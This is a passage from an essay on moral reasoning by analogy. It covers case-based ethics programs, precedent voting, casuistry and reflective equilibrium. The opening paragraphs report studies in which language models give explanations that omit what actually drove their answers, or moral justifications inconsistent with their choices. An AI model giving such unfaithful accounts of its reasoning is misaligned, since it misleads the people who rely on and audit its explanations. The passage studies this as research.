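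The model may have inferred from the three approvals that such complaints justify a refund, which is roughly what a person would do with precedents. It may instead have followed the approvals and then looked for something the cases had in common. A further experiment could keep the approvals but give the past customers a different complaint. If the model still approved the refund as often, the missing mode would not have been its reason. Precedents based on a different request influenced the model less, which suggests that similarity to the new case does matter. But those precedents differed in many ways at once, so they don't show which similarities matter.

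A language model's explanation may leave out what influenced its answer, so there is good reason to check it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models worked examples in which the correct answer was always the first option. The models became more likely to choose the first option on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the answer.

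The moral reasons a language model states can also fail to match its decisions. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat (2026) analysed more than 600 responses by 13 language models to six classic moral dilemmas. Some models systematically gave justifications that were inconsistent with the actions they chose. Another language model scored the responses, so the results depend partly on that model's interpretation. The dilemmas included no precedents, so the study gives reason to distrust moral explanations in general but is not direct evidence about analogies.

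Systems that let precedents vote avoid part of this problem, because anyone can count the votes and see which cases produced the answer, but the votes don't fully explain it. In Chen and Zhang's method, the model has access to each past decision when it judges whether the case is relevant, so its selection could be biased towards precedents that support a particular verdict. CaseLaw stores the moderators' rationale with each case so that people can audit decisions, but the rationale plays no part in the vote. It explains the moderators' decision on the old post, whereas the system labelled the new post because it was similar to the old one.

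## What an analogy cannot guarantee about a moral conclusion

A program can retrieve suitable precedents, correctly match them to a new case and count their votes, and still recommend something wrong. The tests of Truth-Teller, SIROCCO, MoralDM and the later systems could not detect such errors, because they compared the programs with ethicists, an ethics board, moderators or ordinary people, who can also be mistaken.

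### True premises and a false conclusion

A simple moral argument from analogy has this form:

1. The source case has features a, b and c.
2. The target case also has features a, b and c.
3. The action in the source case was right.
4. Therefore, the corresponding action in the target case is right.

An analogy's premises can be true when its conclusion is false. Someone who throws a bomb onto a restaurant patio acts deliberately, saves nine guests and kills one. So does someone who throws a guest onto the bomb. If most of Waldmann and Dieterich's participants were right, the first action is acceptable and the second is not, even though they share these features.

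Logicians call an argument by analogy invalid, which means that its premises don't guarantee its conclusion. They may still support it, to widely varying degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example of very strong support from engineering. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by running water through a system of pipes, because the same equations describe both. At the weak extreme, an analogy shows only that a conclusion is worth considering. The current version of the entry quotes Charles Darwin, who thought the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". That was enough for Darwin, because he could then check whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts. A moral conclusion has no comparable test, so the analogy has to provide more of the support.

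The argument becomes valid if we add the principle that every action with features a, b and c is right. *Analogical Reasoning* (Sunstein, 2021) lists finding such a principle as the fourth of five steps in legal analogy, and calls it the crucial and most difficult one. But once we have the principle, we no longer need the source case, because the conclusion follows from the principle and the facts of the target. Partly for this reason, some legal theorists deny that analogy is a separate kind of reasoning. *Bad beginnings* (Alexander, 1996) calls analogical reasoning in law a fantasy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* reports no consensus on whether such arguments have any rational force, and finds it unclear why a similarity between two situations is a reason to treat them alike.

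Comparing cases can help people discover which principles they accept. A reader may believe that a right to life entitles people to whatever they need to survive, then realize after considering Thomson's violinist case that she doesn't believe this. The case is useful even if the final argument doesn't mention it. This justifies people's use of analogies better than MoralDM's, because MoralDM can transfer a decision from one case to another without formulating any principle.

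### Likeness does not settle relevance

In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that similarity explains very little until someone says which respects count. One of his examples is luggage at an airport. An onlooker may group the bags by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination. Each grouping is accurate, but none is correct for every purpose.

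Goodman also showed why counting shared properties doesn't help. Suppose that any group of things defines a property, so that two things share a property whenever some group contains both. In a universe of n things, each of the other n − 2 things can be inside or outside such a group. The number of properties that any two things share is therefore

2ⁿ⁻²

which is the same for every pair. If the universe contained only the two cases about dangerous buildings and the case about misleading advertising, each pair would share exactly two properties: the group containing just that pair and the group containing all three. By this count, the building cases are no more alike than either is to the advertising case. Most such groups are silly, of course, and any sensible person ignores them. But ignoring them means deciding which properties matter, and a measure of similarity can't make that decision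 because it depends on it.

People usually decide which similarities are relevant without effort. *Analogy Expertise and Experience*, an article on legal reasoning, argues that a lawyer first perceives a similarity, and that her knowledge, training and experience shape what she perceives. This explains well how someone can notice a relevant similarity before stating a principle, and it suggests that a program with enough experience might do the same. It gives less reason to trust that the perception is correct, since a profession's training can pass on its prejudices along with its knowledge.

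In *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, Sunstein (2001) applies this problem to programs in an objection to HYPO. He imagines a state where employers can normally dismiss anyone for any reason. Its courts have protected employees who refused to commit a crime, claimed workers' compensation or helped the police investigate their employer. They have not protected employees who smoked on the premises, reported a bank's possible regulatory violations to a credit bureau or campaigned for a candidate outside work. An airline now dismisses a copilot for refusing to fly a plane that the copilot considers unsafe.

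Two principles fit all six precedents:

- An employer may never dismiss someone for reasonably judging that an action is necessary to save lives.
- An employer may always dismiss someone for refusing a superior's reasonable order, if the order is job-related and doesn't require a crime.

The copilot wins under one principle and loses under the other. Sunstein says that to choose between them, a court has to ask whether protecting copilots would make flying safer overall, whether copilots would ground planes over minor worries, and which principle fits better with the court's other commitments. HYPO can find the six cases and list how each resembles the copilot's, but it can't evaluate the principles. Sunstein concludes that HYPO doesn't reason by analogy the way lawyers do, though he accepts that it is a much better research tool than a keyword search.

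The usual advice to look for the reasons behind a precedent has the same difficulty. Leiter Reports' *Realism about Precedent* (2022) explains that lawyers typically judge relevant similarity by the reasons an earlier court gave or that they can attribute to it. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter, whose paper it describes, counts himself among the realists who are sceptical about this. In the copilot case, a lawyer can attribute either principle to the earlier courts without contradicting their decisions.

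Engle (2002), in *Smoke and Mirrors or Science?*, replied to Sunstein that programming an analogy is easy. In his example, each case has three values:

| Case | Values |
|---|---|
| I | 1, 2, 3 |
| II | A, B, C |
| III | A, 2, 3 |
| New case | 1, 2, C |

The new case shares two values with Case I and one with each of the others, so the program applies the outcome of Case I. Engle adds that a program could learn how much weight to give a new feature by trying different weights, with a person confirming or rejecting the results. Programs can do all this, but his example assumes that the three positions matter equally. If only the third matters, the program should have followed Case II. And a person who corrects the weights supplies the evaluation that Sunstein thought was missing.

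Sunstein limited his claim to the technology of his day. He conceded that future programs might propose competing principles and give reasons for preferring one, perhaps by testing their effects or by checking them against what a community already accepts. Language models can do part of this, since they can state both copilot principles and write a plausible case for each. It is less clear whether they choose well. In the experiment with refund requests, changing only the decisions attached to past cases changed a model's answer.

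### The case that someone describes

Even a perfect standard of relevance can only be applied to the facts provided. In *Principles and Particularity* (1994), the bioethicist John Arras tells a hospital patient's story twice. In the short version, a drug user with HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis keeps leaving his room and may infect other people. The question is whether the hospital may lock him in.

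In the longer version, his room was very cold and the hospital was short of blankets. The staff had promised him a television and a telephone, and when neither worked he went looking for them. A resident had him handcuffed to the bed by his hands and feet. The resident in charge of his care, who was pregnant and afraid of infection, had never spoken to him. He refused one drug when it was a painful injection into the muscle but accepted it through a vein.

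A program given the short version would probably match it to cases about quarantine. The longer version also resembles cases in which an institution neglects someone and then punishes the resulting defiance. Arras thinks the doctors and nurses, left to themselves, would probably have supplied something like the short version. Vocabulary can have a similar effect. The program will retrieve different precedents if a coder records the removal of a feeding tube as "killing" rather than "ending ineffective treatment", and the moral disagreement may be about which description is correct.

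Skilled arguers exploit this freedom. In a dissertation on precedent, Stevens (2016) notes that an arguer can always find some similarity or difference between two cases, and can describe one case to draw attention to the similarities she considers relevant. An opponent can answer with a different description, which is a reason to let both parties encode the dispute.

### When precedents compete

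Agreement on the relevant features still leaves their weights open. In an invented example, a bus driver tells his therapist that he sometimes blacks out at the wheel, and she must decide whether to inform his employer. Her case library contains two precedents, both correctly judged:

- **Precedent A:** An accountant in therapy admits that he got his job by lying about his degree. His therapist rightly keeps the secret.
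- **Precedent B:** A court sends an unemployed man to therapy, where he says that he plans to shoot his brother. His therapist rightly warns the brother.

| Feature of the bus driver's case | Shared with A | Shared with B |
|---|---|---|
| The therapist learned of it in confidence | Yes | Yes |
| The client came to therapy voluntarily | Yes | No |
| Disclosure would cost the client his job | Yes | No |
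| Someone could be killed | No | Yes |
| **Score with equal weights** | **3** | **2** |
| **Score if danger to life counts triple** | **3** | **4** |

With equal weights, Precedent A scores higher, so the analogy supports the therapist staying silent. If danger to life has weight w and every other feature has a weight of 1, A scores 3 and B scores 1 + w, so B scores higher when w exceeds 2.

The person encoding the cases can reverse the result without changing any weights. Suppose she replaces "someone could be killed" with three entries: a life is in danger, the people at risk don't know it, and a warning could protect them. The bus driver's case and Precedent B share all three, so B again scores 4. Even with equal weights, the result depends on how finely she divides the facts.

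Most people would surely give the danger more weight than the other features. They would agree with each other less if the driver's only problem were that he occasionally braked too late. Horty's constraint would leave the question open in both versions, because each precedent lacks a factor that favours the opposite decision. HYPO would also leave A and B unranked. Both methods avoid relying on invented weights, but they leave the decision to the therapist.

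Carson Strong, whose procedure for casuistry influenced Truth-Teller, considers this kind of comparison a strength. He argues in *Critiques of casuistry and why they are mistaken* that four of five common objections fail against Albert Jonsen's version of casuistry, and that all five fail if the casuist compares a case with two or more paradigms. Looking at both precedents keeps the therapist from considering only the one that favours silence, but she still has to weigh the danger to decide which is closer.

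### Source cases with the wrong verdict

The therapist could at least rely on both verdicts, but when a stored verdict is wrong, a better match makes the program more likely to repeat the mistake.

Judges have some protection against analogies to poorly justified cases. According to Lamond's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* (2006), an earlier case has no weight as an analogy if the court finds it lacks a convincing rationale. A program that stores only facts and verdicts can't apply this test. Olson and Forbus's program without axioms accepted every reversed moral norm in its training data.

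Voting helps if the mistakes are independent. Suppose that each of five precedents has an 80% chance of being right. The chance that at least three of them are right is

10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.94

If five cases all apply the same doctrine, and that doctrine has an 80% chance of being right, their vote also has only an 80% chance of being right. Adding more such cases would not raise the figure.

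Moral mistakes often come from a shared doctrine. Arras notes that doctors ranked a patient's right to the truth above sparing him distress only after a long struggle, and that in some countries the debate continued when he wrote. A case library drawn from an earlier generation of doctors might contain hundreds of cases in which hiding a cancer diagnosis counted as good practice. A program that consulted this library would find wide agreement among the cases and advise the doctor to lie.

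Casuists reasonably answer this by relying on paradigms. As Arras explains, people are more certain that the Nazi doctors' experiments on prisoners were wrong than of any theory about why, and most would reject a theory that implied the experiments were acceptable. A library of such cases would contain few errors, but it would also be small, and most new questions would differ greatly from every case in it.

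### Cases without a close precedent

*Return of Casuistry*, an article in a theological journal, says that casuistry tends to emerge when people face new moral problems that existing principles don't cover. Its example is HIV testing. Most medical tests looked for an existing health crisis, but an HIV test could reveal one that might arrive ten or fifteen years later. The article treats the case as preparation for genetic screening, which raises the same issue more widely.

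But precedents, like principles, can fail to cover a case. Precedents about ordinary blood tests resemble the HIV case in almost every respect except how far in the future the illness lies, which is what makes the case difficult. A program that always returns the nearest case will return one of these precedents without indicating that anything is missing, unless someone thought to record that delay.

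A case can also be very different from a paradigm of wrongdoing and still be wrong. Arras describes a proposed study of nursing home patients with Alzheimer's disease who refuse to eat. The patients can't give informed consent, and the paradigm of research without consent is the Nazi experiments. A casuist would compare the two in detail. Filming people at meals in a regulated home, with their families' agreement and a committee's oversight, is very different from freezing prisoners to death. These differences weaken the comparison, so the study might be acceptable, but they don't show that it is. To approve the study, the casuist needs a paradigm of acceptable research that it resembles, or a principle that permits it.

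Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019), in *Reasoning with Legal Cases*, argued that analogies in new situations often depend on real-world details that no list of factors contains. They thought it infeasible, and likely to remain so, for programs to use such analogies, because this would require a comprehensive description of common-sense knowledge. Language models have since weakened the argument, because they can relate unfamiliar details in ordinary prose without anyone writing that description. They still have to determine which of those details matter morally.

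### Agreement and correctness

MoralDM's majority standard suits a model of human judgment, but using the same answers as moral advice requires another premise, such as "whatever most people judge right is right". That premise has many historical counterexamples, including the long acceptance of slavery.

In the food convoy dilemma, the majorities in the original and Iranian surveys gave opposite answers. If there is one right answer, at least one majority was wrong. If the right answer depends on the culture, a designer has to defend that claim on other grounds, because a survey can't establish it.

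Agreement can still count as evidence. It is more persuasive when people reach it separately, know the facts and have nothing to gain, and a program could record these conditions with each verdict. Agreement also has practical value, because public bodies sometimes need to agree on a case without agreeing on the reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*, also by Arras, recounts Stephen Toulmin's experience with an American commission on research ethics. Its members often agreed about contentious matters, such as experiments on prisoners and children, although they would never have agreed on their deepest reasons. But people with different reasons may give different answers when the facts change, so their agreement on one case is an uncertain guide to the next.

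*Can phronesis save the life of medical ethics?* is more pessimistic about reaching agreement at all. Jonsen and Toulmin's casuistry relies on phronesis, or practical wisdom, which the article argues requires attention to the goods at stake in a case as well as its details. People who disagree about those goods are unlikely to reach a consensus by studying cases. The commission is some evidence to the contrary, though its members may have shared more values than they realised.

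### The dispute over casuistry

Pascal attacked the Jesuits over a different risk, that someone with enough cases and authorities can justify almost anything. Many casuists of his time accepted probabilism, a doctrine that allowed a person to follow an opinion that a respected theologian had defended, even if the opposite opinion had better support. In 1679, Pope Innocent XI condemned 65 lax propositions, mostly from casuists' writings.

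Pascal's objection would apply to a modern case library if its users could pick the precedents they liked, or reword a question until a favourable one appeared. HYPO is designed to produce arguments for both sides. This is harmless in court, where an opponent can answer, but someone consulting a program about his own conduct may have no opponent.

On Jonsen and Toulmin's account, a good casuist has to begin with paradigms that nearly everyone accepts and justify each step away from them. This requirement answers the charge that casuistry permits anything, since some conclusions are too close to a paradigm of wrongdoing for anyone to defend honestly. It is less effective for cases halfway between two paradigms, where an honest casuist and a dishonest one may say much the same things.

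Arras was sympathetic to casuistry but criticised the claim that it can do without principles. Toulmin held that principles merely remind people of past decisions. Arras objected that a casuist must already have some norm of relevance, even an unstated one, to assign a new case to one group of precedents instead of another. In his encyclopedia entry, he wrote that analogical reasoning "is not self-directed" and compared it to an engine that needs a steering wheel. He also argued that principles formed by reflecting on cases can guide later decisions. For example, a rule of confidentiality may come from many particular judgments and still give a doctor a reason to keep the next patient's secret.

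Jonsen's version of casuistry accepts most of this, since it defines a paradigm as a case to which a principle applies especially clearly. The remaining disagreement with Toulmin is over whether principles justify anything. The programs are closer to Jonsen, since Truth-Teller has a hierarchy of reasons, SIROCCO a code of ethics and MoralDM a list of protected values. If Arras is right, these are essential to the method, and a program with only a matcher like SME would have no moral direction.

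### Revising cases and principles together

If cases depend on principles and principles grow out of cases, people can try to use each to correct the other. Goodman described this technique, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014). John Rawls later named it reflective equilibrium and made it central to moral philosophy.

For example, the therapist might begin with the principle that a therapist must never reveal what a client says. This conflicts with Precedent B, where the therapist was right to warn the brother. Most people would keep that verdict and change the principle to allow disclosure when someone's life is in danger. Suppose her library also contains a case in which a therapist's silence about a client who drove despite untreated epilepsy was judged right. The new principle conflicts with that verdict, so she must either overturn the verdict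 or limit the exception to deliberate killing. She keeps revising until her principles and verdicts agree.

This narrows the problem of mistaken source cases because it gives her a reason to reopen an old verdict, which voting among precedents never does. It also makes her state which features she considers relevant and which outweigh others. GenEth's check for contradictory verdicts automates a small part of this process.

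The method doesn't determine what to revise. One person might overturn the verdict about epilepsy while another narrows the exception, and both could end with a consistent set of beliefs. People who start from terrible judgments can also be consistent. A slaveholding society could have matched its principles closely to its verdicts, just as a consistent set of bad precedents remains binding under Horty's constraint. A more demanding version of the method also includes background beliefs, some of them factual, which would have challenged slaveholders' claims about the people they enslaved. Arras thinks this overall coherence is a more realistic aim than proof, but he expects it to leave most difficult questions in dispute for a long time.

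### Principles, abstention and human review

A safeguard that takes less work is to set a few principles in advance, like Olson and Forbus's axioms, and reject any analogy that violates them. These checks mainly catch mistaken source cases, if the program can connect the case to a principle.

Principles leave much of the problem of relevance unsolved, because someone has to interpret them. Arras gives the example of the rule that doctors should act in the best interests of a severely impaired newborn. Some people would say that life itself is always in the child's interest, others would count only pleasure and pain, and others would consider whether the child could ever live a recognisably human life. Some philosophers recommend adding detailed exceptions to a principle until it settles the case. Arras doubts that this avoids the difficulty, since whoever writes the exceptions has to weigh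 the same conflicting values.

A program can also return no answer. This helps when no precedent is close or when good precedents conflict, because the program can detect low similarity and narrow margins. If it required a lead of at least two points, it would not have answered the question about the bus driver with either set of weights. Abstention does little about irrelevant similarities, omitted facts or shared prejudices, since these can produce a high score and a large margin. Abstention also has consequences, because the bus driver keeps driving until someone else decides. Arras's encyclopedia entry makes a similar point about hospital ethicists, who can't end a consultation in uncertainty as a seminar can.

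Human reviewers can deal with some of what abstention misses by noticing an absurd comparison, asking for missing facts or changing the question. At one hospital, a family wanted to reduce a patient's treatment, and some staff objected that an intensive care unit exists to provide aggressive treatment. Arras's colleague Nancy Dubler suggested that the case was really about how to offer hospice care inside the unit, and both sides welcomed the idea. A program choosing between precedents for continuing and for stopping treatment would probably have missed that option.

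Dubler could do this because she took part in the discussion. A reviewer who sees only the coded facts and three suggested precedents has much less information, and the suggestions may influence her. Reviewers may also share the mistakes in their profession's case library, as doctors who believed in hiding diagnoses from patients would have. Including patients or outsiders would help, although a more varied panel will disagree more often.

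### The gaps that deduction shares

A designer might respond to these problems by deducing verdicts from a moral theory instead. Deduction does remove the logical gap, since true premises then guarantee a true conclusion. Most of the other gaps reappear in some form:

| Gap in analogy | What happens in deduction from a theory |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant similarities | The theory states what is relevant, but people dispute the theory |
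| Incomplete descriptions | Someone still has to describe the case |
| Competing precedents | Duties can conflict, unless the theory ranks them or has only one |
| Mistaken source cases | A mistaken principle leads to many mistaken verdicts |
| No close precedent | The theory may cover the case but be too general to settle it |
| Agreement without correctness | The same, if the theory's support comes from people's judgments |

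Arras gives an example of how a valid deduction can hide a conflict. It is wrong to lie to patients, Dr Jones lied to a patient, and so Dr Jones did something wrong. The argument leaves out that she lied to help the patient recover. Someone who thinks her reason could justify the lie will reject the first premise, at least as a rule without exceptions.

Moral theories have an advantage over analogies when duties conflict. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended utilitarianism partly because it offers a common measure for cases in which, for example, keeping a promise would mean failing to rescue a stranger. A precedent about promises and another about rescues provide no such measure. However, utilitarians disagree about what to measure and whether to apply the measure to individual acts or general rules. Arras adds that people who share a theory may still disagree about euthanasia because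 they value biological life differently, predict different consequences or have different attitudes to risk.

Theories can also be too general to settle a particular decision. The philosopher Norman Daniels spent decades developing an account of fair access to health care based on Rawls's theory of justice, and at first hoped it would guide decisions about rationing. According to the encyclopedia, he now accepts that the theory isn't detailed enough and that a fair process of public deliberation has to settle what it leaves open.
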